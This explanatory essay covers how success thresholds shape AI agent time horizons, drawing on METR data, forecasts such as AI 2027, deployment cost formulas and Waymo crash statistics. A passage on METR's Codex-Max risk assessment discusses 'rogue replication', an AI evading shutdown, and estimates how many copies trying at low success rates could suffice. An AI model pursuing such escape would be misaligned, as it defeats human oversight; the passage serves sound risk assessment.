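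The length limit can determine whether the curves cross, because a response cut off at the limit counts as a failure. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the curves didn't cross. DeepScaleR's starting model was cut off on 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR. At 16,000 tokens the curves crossed, but not convincingly. At 32,000 the crossover was statistically significant.

Yang also trained one small base model in several ways and tested the results on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096 attempts, though only one crossover met the full standard. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at the end. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@k curve.

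The crossover is therefore real for some models, but it is usually small and depends on the training method. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR also teaches new reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. But it also found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems and open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

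### When a 5% success rate is useful

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each of 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and 90 for a 99% chance. Low success rates therefore matter wherever results are easy to check. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, so a mathematician can discard 49 failures without reading them. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can run each exploit and see whether it works. Someone assessing the danger of AI-assisted hacking shouldn't dismiss a model because it fails 95% of the time.

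The cost of checking can also reverse a ranking. The expected cost of one success is the combined cost of an attempt and its check, divided by the success rate. Suppose model A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while model B costs $20 and succeeds half the time. If checking is free, a success costs $20 from A and $40 from B. If each check costs $5, those costs rise to $120 from A and $50 from B.

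The check must also be accurate. If it accepts 1% of failed attempts and the model succeeds 5% of the time, 16% of accepted results are wrong. On a task the model can't do at all, every accepted result is wrong.

### Why repeated attempts often fail together

The 92% figure applies if the model has a 5% chance of solving the particular task. Usually 5% is an average over many tasks, and the model may have a good chance on a few and almost none on the rest. Each new attempt uses the same weights and usually the same instructions, so a missing piece of knowledge or a misreading of the problem is likely to recur. A first failure is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

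The effect can be large. In the table, the average success rate stays at 5% and the rates on individual tasks follow a beta distribution, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-5.

| Correlation between attempts | Chance of a success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 13% |

GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggested a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation could differ on tasks with such a low success rate, but even a correlation of 0.1 removes much of the benefit of repeated attempts.

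A few attempts per task can't show how much repetition will help. Yang compares a problem with a 1% success rate to one with a 0.01% rate. Both would probably show no successes in ten attempts, but over 256 attempts the chance of at least one success is 92% for the first and 2.5% for the second. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do in 50 attempts should run about 50 on each of many tasks. After 50 failed attempts at one particular problem, a different model or a hint may help more than another attempt.

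## Forecasting from 50% and 80% horizons

A forecaster mostly needs to know how fast horizons are growing, while someone choosing a model for a job needs to know how it performs today at the success rate the job demands. The growth rate can be the same at every threshold even if the horizons themselves differ by a factor of five. In METR's 2025 data, Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal rates, with the 50% horizon of the best models doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

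A doubling time is more robust than a horizon because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times. Some more than doubled the horizons, but none changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

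### The case for 50%

With equal growth at both thresholds, a forecaster can use whichever is easier to measure. Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of n independent tasks whose length is close to its horizon at success rate q. The squared standard error of the logarithm of that horizon is about

1/(n·β²·q(1 − q))

For a success threshold q, the product q(1 − q) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%. Measuring an 80% horizon as precisely as a 50% horizon therefore takes 1.6 times as many tasks, and a 99% horizon takes 25 times as many. Faulty tasks also shorten the 50% horizon less. With a slope of 0.84, making 2% of the tasks impossible shortens it by about 5%, compared with about 12% for the 80% horizon.

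METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons, and adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

The agreement between the doubling times of 207 and 204 days supports that expectation less than it seems to. The fitted midpoint doubled almost 12 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes. If the slope had fallen from 0.84 to 0.58 over that period, the 80% horizon would have gone through only about one fewer doubling, and its doubling time would have been roughly 10% longer. A trend fitted over six years can easily fail to show a change in slope that began in the final year.

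The advantage of 50% also disappears when models outgrow the tasks. By early 2026, the best models' 50% horizons fell where TH1.1 had few tasks and METR had timed people on hardly any of them. The same models' 80% horizons, around an hour, were still within the range of well-measured tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings.

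### Late 2025 and early 2026

The two trends diverged in the second half of 2025. On TH1.0, the 50% horizon rose from 137 minutes for GPT-5 to 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 289 for Claude Opus 4.5, while their 80% horizons were 25, 32 and 27 minutes. The table shows the doubling times implied by METR's figures between o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and each of the two models released that November.

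| From o3 to | Task set | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4.5 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.1 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 months | 9 months |

On TH1.1, the 80% horizon kept growing, though more slowly than the 50% horizon. On the first task set, its growth appeared to have almost stopped in data through Opus 4.5, but most of that apparent stagnation came from a single model on a task set with few long tasks.

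Opus 4.6 widened the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons again in February 2026. Before METR corrected its fitting mistake, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose from 42 to 63 minutes. Over the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, the uncorrected 50% horizon doubled every three and a half months and the 80% horizon every seven months. The correction makes this difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

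These comparisons are between single models, and the errors are large. If Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time at 50% would also be seven months. A shared slope would make the two doubling times identical, but only because it assumes a fixed ratio between the horizons.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also explain the slowdown in the 80% horizons, even if the models' true curves never changed shape relative to one another. If ability grew steadily, a horizon would grow quickly through the stretch and then slow down at about half an hour, where the 80% horizons were in late 2025. The 50% horizons had already passed the stretch, so they would have kept growing at their usual rate. METR's logistic fits would show this effect only faintly, so it probably explains at most part of the slowdown.

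Sometimes the threshold makes little difference to what a forecaster should learn. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. The longest horizon she started from was Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. By METR's first estimate, Opus 4.6 achieved two-thirds of the predicted growth, measured in doublings. Less than a fifth of the time between Opus 4.5's release and the end of 2026 had passed by then. If the 80% horizon had been expected to grow by the same factor, Opus 4.6 would have achieved about a quarter of that growth. Progress was faster than predicted by both measures, but only slightly faster at 80%.

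### What a falling slope would do to the trends

A model's log horizon is ln h − L/β, where h is its 50% horizon, β is the slope of its success curve, and L is the log-odds of the required success rate. If β stays constant from one model to the next, the horizon at every success rate grows by the same factor as h. If β falls, horizons for success rates above 50% grow less than h does, and the shortfall is larger at higher success rates. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, the 50% horizon doubled, but the implied β fell from 0.81 to 0.58, which cancelled nearly all the gain at 80%.

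The next table uses hypothetical figures to extend such a fall over two years. The midpoint starts at four hours and doubles every four months, while the slope drops by 0.2 a year.

| | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 4 hours | 47 minutes | 65 seconds |
| After one year | 0.65 | 32 hours | 3 h 48 min | 98 seconds |
| After two years | 0.45 | 256 hours | 11 h 46 min | 34 seconds |

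The 80% horizon doubles every 5.3 months in the first year and every 7.4 months in the second. The 99% horizon rises slightly and then shrinks, so models would be getting worse at work that requires very high reliability while their 50% horizon grew 64-fold. METR's expectation for higher thresholds therefore depends on slopes staying roughly constant.

Newer models have tended to have flatter curves. One argument is that their slopes are falling towards that of people's own success curve, which Opus 4.5's first slope of 0.58 almost matched. If so, the fall should end near 0.58, and the 50% and 80% trends should then run parallel again. The move from 0.84 to 0.58 would delay the 80% horizon by about one doubling, or four months at recent rates, and the 99% horizon by three and a half doublings, or 14 months.

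The trend in slopes is too noisy to extrapolate, as the LessWrong post about 444 billion minutes acknowledged, and it weakened further when Opus 4.5's slope rose to 0.68 on TH1.1. AI models also may not converge on the human slope. That slope comes from a mix of people with different skills, some of whom gave up for lack of interest, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI model to reproduce that mix.

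A forecaster can allow for a fall in slope without predicting one by making two forecasts of the 80% horizon, one with a constant slope and one with a slope that declines to 0.58. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about two, which is less than the uncertainty in the latest models' 50% horizons. For the 99% horizon, the same two assumptions give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 12, which is too much for the forecast to be useful.

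### METR's update of November 2026

On TH2, the harder task set of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the 2025 paper's doubling time of 207 days. If slopes stayed constant, the 80% horizon would also grow tenfold. If slopes fell from 0.85 to 0.65 over the year, the 80% horizon would grow about sixfold, doubling every 4.6 months.

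A forecast may depend more on the kind of task than on the difference between 3.6 and 4.6 months. According to Newsroom America, METR also gave models work that requires judgement. When the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that never succeeds at a kind of work has no measurable horizon there at 50% or at 80%, so neither trend can be used to predict when models will be able to do that work.

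The research group Epoch AI found a similar limit in its study of whether AI progress has sped up. The three measures that showed an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated. METR has found that horizons grow exponentially in other domains too, but from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

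### The risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 assessment of Codex-Max, METR used the 50% trend to judge whether OpenAI's next models could be dangerous. It considered two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down.

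METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated Codex-Max's 50% horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, and projected the horizon forward. It started the projection from a date before the release, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. It judged that most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that models with such horizons would be unlikely to pose either threat.

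The report mentions the 80% horizon only as a supplement, putting it at about a quarter of the 50% horizon unless robustness improved significantly. That gives a worst-case 80% horizon of 3 hours 21 minutes. It would be 2 hours 29 minutes using Codex-Max's ratio of 5.4 between the 50% and 80% horizons, from the same report, and 78 minutes using Opus 4.6's corrected ratio of 10.3.

For the threat of faster research, extrapolating at 50% is cautious. Suppose that a person reviews each result, which takes a share r of the time the task would have taken by hand, and redoes every failed task from scratch. If the agent's success rate is p, the human time left is

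r + (1 − p)

A tenfold speed-up requires this to be below 0.1, so p must exceed 0.9 + r. If reviewing takes 5% of the original time, the agent has to succeed more than 95% of the time. With Codex-Max's slope, even METR's worst-case model would reach 95% only on tasks of up to about 26 minutes. METR similarly argues that reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need nearly full automation. Quick automatic checks and repeated attempts would lower the required success rate.

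The success rate needed for rogue replication is less clear. METR expects it to be high, because the agent would have to carry out complex operations while people tried to stop it. But if many copies could try and failed attempts had little consequence, a 10% success rate might be enough. On the same curve, the worst-case model would succeed 10% of the time on tasks of about 175 hours, more than four working weeks. Those tasks are far longer than any METR had tested, but the example shows that a 50% threshold is cautious only for dangers that require success more than half the time.

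Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close to the worst-case forecast for OpenAI's models, a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, two months early. METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon, in February 2026, was above that limit, and the corrected estimate was an hour and a half below it. But its 80% horizon was 70 minutes, about a third of the 3 hours 21 minutes implied by METR's ratio. It would have to double more than one and a half times to reach the limit at 80%.

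### AI 2027

Confusing 50% and 80% horizons can make a forecast look right or wrong. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI automates its own development within a few years, used 80% horizons. One of its trend lines was superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *Shortform* noted that this line reached four hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours by December and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential line.

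Opus 4.5's 50% horizon that December was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes on TH1.0 and 42 minutes on TH1.1, short of the line by factors of about nine and six respectively. Closing even the smaller gap would take two and a half doublings, which is nine months at the rate METR reported in November 2026 and 17 months at the 2025 paper's rate. Someone who compared the scenario with METR's better-known 50% figure would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead of schedule.

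A forecast can be wrong about intermediate horizons and still be right about what follows. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group, which includes some of the people who wrote that scenario, now expects an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

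METR's estimate was the largest single reason for the change. The simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues list don't need a threshold for task success, because they use measures such as research judgement, staff productivity and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. But METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and some of the other measures rely on employees' reports of their own productivity.

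### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares 80% horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, with OpenAI's and Google's internal ones. The internal figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers its researchers' use of agents, and the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

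Both sides of the comparison use an 80% threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam used the index score of each company's own model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark estimate for the matching OpenAI model would then be about six and a half hours.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks allow a rough check at 50%. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. If these are the same agents that had the 12-minute horizon, a logistic curve through both points has a slope of about 0.58 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On the benchmark, a slope between 0.84 and 0.60 would put the matching model's 50% horizon between 34 and 67 hours.

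| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from benchmarks, same model | 34 to 67 hours | 6.6 hours |
| OpenAI's internal work | about 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Ratio | 16 to 31 | 33 |

Changing the threshold alters the gap by a factor of two at most, while the change from benchmark tasks to internal work accounts for a factor of at least 16. Comparing a benchmark's 50% horizon with the company's 80% horizon would mix the two effects and give a ratio of at least 170. The benchmark row is uncertain because its horizon is converted from an index score and is longer than METR could measure reliably on TH1.1.

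There are two reasons to expect shorter horizons on internal work than on METR's tasks. First, METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Second, METR times people who have never seen the project, and an employee who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. The same agent would therefore have a shorter horizon if tasks were measured by how long they take employees.

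Some internal tasks may also be impossible as stated, an objection that Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.84 on the possible tasks, the impossible ones shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.3. The ratio between the two horizons rises from about 5 to 9, close to the ratio of 11 in OpenAI's figures. If one task in five were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. A 12-minute horizon could therefore partly reflect how often researchers give agents impossible tasks.

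Averaging over different kinds of work also flattens the curve. Udinmwen reports a success rate of 79% on checking training runs and about 25% on complex code for inference (running finished models). With a slope of 0.84, task lengths would have to differ 18-fold to produce that gap. Length may well explain some of it, but a company deciding what to delegate would learn more from the two success rates than from one horizon for all its work.

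The flat curve also reconciles two seemingly conflicting descriptions of OpenAI's agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the curve with a 12-minute 80% horizon, an agent would still complete about a fifth of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. Such an agent could be very useful to a researcher who can choose suitable tasks and discard failures.

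Naam's argument about growth matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would only delay the trend. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's data predicted. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will become less accurate every month.

However, the internal tasks may have changed during those months. OpenAI reported that its researchers gave agents increasingly complex work as the agents improved. If the tasks became harder because the code was less familiar or the goals were vaguer, and not because the tasks were longer, success on tasks that take humans a given amount of time would rise slowly even while the agents improved quickly. A small share of new, very difficult requests would lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. OpenAI could measure the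 effect by running each new agent on a fixed sample of tasks from June and reporting the success rate for every task length.

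## Choosing a threshold for safety-critical deployment

Someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI model can work out the success rate it needs from what is at stake. Let V be what a success is worth compared with not delegating the job, and L the cost of a failure that nobody notices. At a success rate of p, delegating gains pV on average and loses (1 − p)L, so it pays when

p > L/(L + V)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 50%. If a correct report saves a company $100 and a wrong one costs it $400, the threshold is 80%. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 99%. In its January 2026 note, METR estimates that some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. By the formula, a failure on those tasks does at least 49 times as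 much harm as a success does good.

### The horizon as a cut-off

One of the scores Nguyen and Fithian use to grade horizons penalises two kinds of error. For a required success rate q, the penalty is q points when the model fails a task shorter than its horizon at that rate, and 1 − q points when it succeeds at a longer one. A user who delegated only the tasks inside the horizon would have suffered that failure and missed that success. At 80% the penalties are 0.8 and 0.2, the same four-to-one ratio as in the company's reports, and at 99% the ratio rises to 99 to one.

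The expected penalty is lowest when the cut-off is at the true horizon. Extending the cut-off to cover one more task with a success rate of p adds an expected q(1 − p) penalty points and removes (1 − q)p, which lowers the total only if p is above q. The 50% horizon is therefore the right cut-off for a user who loses as much from a failure as they gain from a success, and the 80% horizon is right for a user who loses four times as much as they gain.

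The Brier score, which also appears in the comparison, is twice the average of these penalties over every level from 0 to 1. Levels above 99% are only a hundredth of that range, so a success curve can have an excellent Brier score and still be badly wrong for a user who needs a 99% success rate.

The stakes determine which jobs to delegate, but not which model should do a particular job. If two models' failures are equally harmful, the better model for a job is the one with the higher success rate on jobs of that length, whatever the threshold. On the original TH1.0 curves, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is better than Claude Opus 4.5 for a ten-minute job (92% to 88%), but Opus 4.5 is better for an eight-hour job (43% to 28%). A strict threshold favours Codex-Max only because it limits delegation to short jobs.

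A single cut-off also assumes that L/V is the same for jobs of every length. Suppose a success saves $100 for each hour of human time, but a failure always costs $500. On Opus 4.5's original curve, delegating a ten-minute job loses $47 on average, while delegating an eight-hour job gains more than $50 despite the much lower success rate, because a success saves $800 instead of $17. In practice, failures on long jobs often cost more. METR expects that an AI model needing half as many human interventions would probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more work.

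### Checks, retries and chains of steps

Checking results lowers the threshold. If a check catches a share d of failures, and a caught failure costs nothing, delegating pays when

p/(1 − p) > (1 − d)·L/V

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, a check that catches 90% of failures lowers the required success rate from 99% to 91%. A check that catches 99% lowers it to 50%, or to 60% if each check costs a fifth of what a success is worth. When checking is perfect and nearly free, as it is for formal proofs, even a model that rarely succeeds can be useful.

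A retry after a caught failure is less likely to succeed than a first attempt, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and the correlation between its runs is 0.7, roughly the figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, its chance of succeeding right after a failure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7), or 24%. With the 99% check and the same stakes, the first attempt is well above the 50% threshold and the retry is well below it. About one in 33 accepted retries would also be wrong, compared with about one in 400 accepted first attempts.

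Chaining steps together raises the threshold for each step. If a job has ten steps and the model succeeds on each one 80% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.8^10 = 11%

if the steps are independent. An 80% chance of completing the whole job requires 97.8% on each step, and a 99% chance requires 99.9%. If the same weakness causes failures at several steps, the steps succeed or fail together more often, and the chance of completing the job is above 11%, though never above 80%.

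Checking each step before starting the next can recover much of the loss. If the check catches 90% of failures and each rejected step is retried independently until it passes, each step that passes is correct 97.6% of the time, and all ten are correct 78% of the time. The gain is smaller if retries mostly repeat the first mistake.

### Extrapolating to 99%

METR's logistic formula gives a 99% horizon for any model with a published midpoint and slope. For the original curves, it gives about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max. Codex-Max's lead, which was only 19% at the 80% threshold, grows to more than sixfold. Other reasonable fits give very different figures:

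| Fit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, separate slopes | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |
| TH1.1, separate slopes | 23 seconds | 42 seconds |
| TH1.1 midpoints, shared slope of 0.84 | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

Opus 4.5's figure varies twelvefold, and in the last row it overtakes Codex-Max's. With Hamilton's Weibull curve, the 99% horizons would be about one-twentieth as long.

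Under the logistic curve, the failure rate also approaches zero as tasks get shorter. But real models sometimes misread an instruction or mistype a command, no matter how easy the task is. The next table adds a constant failure rate to the original curves without changing their midpoints or slopes. Barry tried a similar reliability ceiling for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Failure rate on trivial tasks | Opus 4.5, 80% horizon | Codex-Max, 80% horizon | Opus 4.5, 99% horizon | Codex-Max, 99% horizon |
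|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 minutes | 32 minutes | 7 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 1 in 200 | 26 minutes | 31 minutes | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | none | none |

If a model fails one trivial task in a hundred, it has no 99% horizon, because its success rate stays below 99% on tasks of any length. Yet the same failures shorten its 80% horizon by only two minutes, far too little for METR to detect. An 80% horizon mostly reflects performance on harder tasks and is barely affected by the rare mistakes that success at 99% depends on.

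METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, partly because they would be very sensitive to the statistical method and to broken tasks. Measuring them would also require hundreds more tasks, varied enough to include the kinds that a model fails in actual use.

### How many runs a demonstration takes

An evaluator with one kind of work in mind can leave out the success curve and test the model on a random sample of that work. If the true success rate is R, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. To show with confidence C that the success rate is at least R, the model must therefore complete

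n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

independent runs without a failure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, use this formula for self-driving cars. At 95% confidence it gives these numbers of runs, with the larger number needed if the test allows one failure:

| Required success rate | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
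| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Each additional nine in the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of test runs needed by about ten. A model that only just meets the requirement will almost always fail the test, because the test is designed to pass such a model no more than 5% of the time. Even better models can fail. When the requirement is 99% and the test is 299 runs without a failure, a model with a true success rate of 99.5% has a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance. A developer who needs to demonstrate 99% therefore needs a model considerably better than that to have a good chance of passing.

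The runs must also come from separate tasks, because repeated runs of one task add little information. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, which is too few to demonstrate a 99% success rate even for a single length.

The sample must also resemble the work the model will do in deployment. A model could process 300 invoices from one supplier without a mistake and then fail on the first invoice from another. Testing it on more invoices from the first supplier would not reveal the problem.

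### Self-driving cars

For some jobs, the alternative to an AI system is a person who also fails. If using the AI system saves S per job, and a success and a failure are worth W and −L whoever does the work, the AI system is the better choice when

p > p_human − S/(W + L)

When failures are extremely harmful, the last term is tiny, so the AI system has to be almost exactly as reliable as a person. That is a very high standard for driving, since the United States had only 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

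Kalra and Paddock used the formula for runs without failure, counting each mile as a run, to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' fatality rate equaled that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

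Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They were more optimistic about less severe outcomes. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and developers could show that a perfect car met that standard within a few million miles.

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). With so few serious crashes, luck could explain part of the difference, but Waymo's true rate is probably at least 87% below the human one, if the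 human rate is accurate.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering an earlier 56.7 million of these miles. It also favored Waymo, with an estimated 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The two results are not independent, because Waymo's current total includes the earlier miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers, using crash reports that companies must file with the government. Its researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles from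 2021 to 2024. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes, so the true reduction would be between about 59% and 75% if the human rate is exact. By city, Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The IIHS paper, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the driverless cars it studied. Other companies can't be compared in the same way because they don't publish how far their cars have driven.

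Waymo still doesn't report a separate result for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national death rate, a fleet would average about three deaths in 271 million miles and have a 5% chance of none. Waymo has only just driven that far, after more than a decade, and only a record with no deaths over that distance would show that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers. The strong evidence is about injuries, which are much more common.

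Nearly all of this evidence also came after Waymo had begun carrying passengers. Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its software through a "safety case", a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses the crash data as a later check on that process. Part of its earlier evidence came from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Developers of AI agents face a similar problem. If a job requires 99.99% reliability, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate it, and will probably have to begin with jobs where failures do little harm or a person can catch them.

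The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini making this point about the RAND report. Waymo changes its software but combines the miles from all versions, so if a new version were worse than the old one, the total would not show it until the new version had driven far enough. Waymo reported in March 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, a single version would need 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles. General-purpose AI models change faster still. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and results for one model are at best indirect evidence about the next.

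### Severe failures and simultaneous failures

An average success rate counts all failures equally and ignores whether they happen together. The cost formula accounts for differences in severity if L is the average cost of a failure, but that average may depend mostly on rare disasters. Suppose model A succeeds 98% of the time and each failure costs $100. Model B succeeds 99% of the time, but one in 50 of its failures deletes a database and costs $50,000, while the rest cost $100. Failures cost an average of $2 per task with A and $11 with B, so A is a much better choice even though it fails twice as often.

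Comparing these models properly would take far more runs than measuring their success rates. Model B deletes a database once in 5,000 tasks, so 299 runs without a failure would provide almost no information about that risk. Crash researchers partly avoid this problem by counting outcomes of different severity separately, which let Waymo and IIHS show that injuries had fallen more than crashes overall.

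Simultaneous failures matter because every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 99% chance of success on a given day, and has enough staff to deal with 25 failures a day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each day and more than 25 almost never do. If the copies always succeed or fail together, the average success rate is the same, but all 1,000 fail on about one day in 100, which overwhelms the staff several times a year.

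Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic signals. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes the incident as exposing the risk of cars losing contact with the people who assist them remotely.

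Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If, say, 70 cars had frozen, the success rate would have been 99% per signal. But 70 frozen cars in one city on one evening do more harm than 70 spread over a year, and Axios notes that hundreds could freeze in an earthquake or a fire. Crash rates capture only part of this harm. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another car hits a stopped Waymo, but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind one.

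A software defect can also produce the same failure throughout a fleet. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Every car with the affected software could make this mistake, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't mean that others, who learned to drive separately, would make it too.

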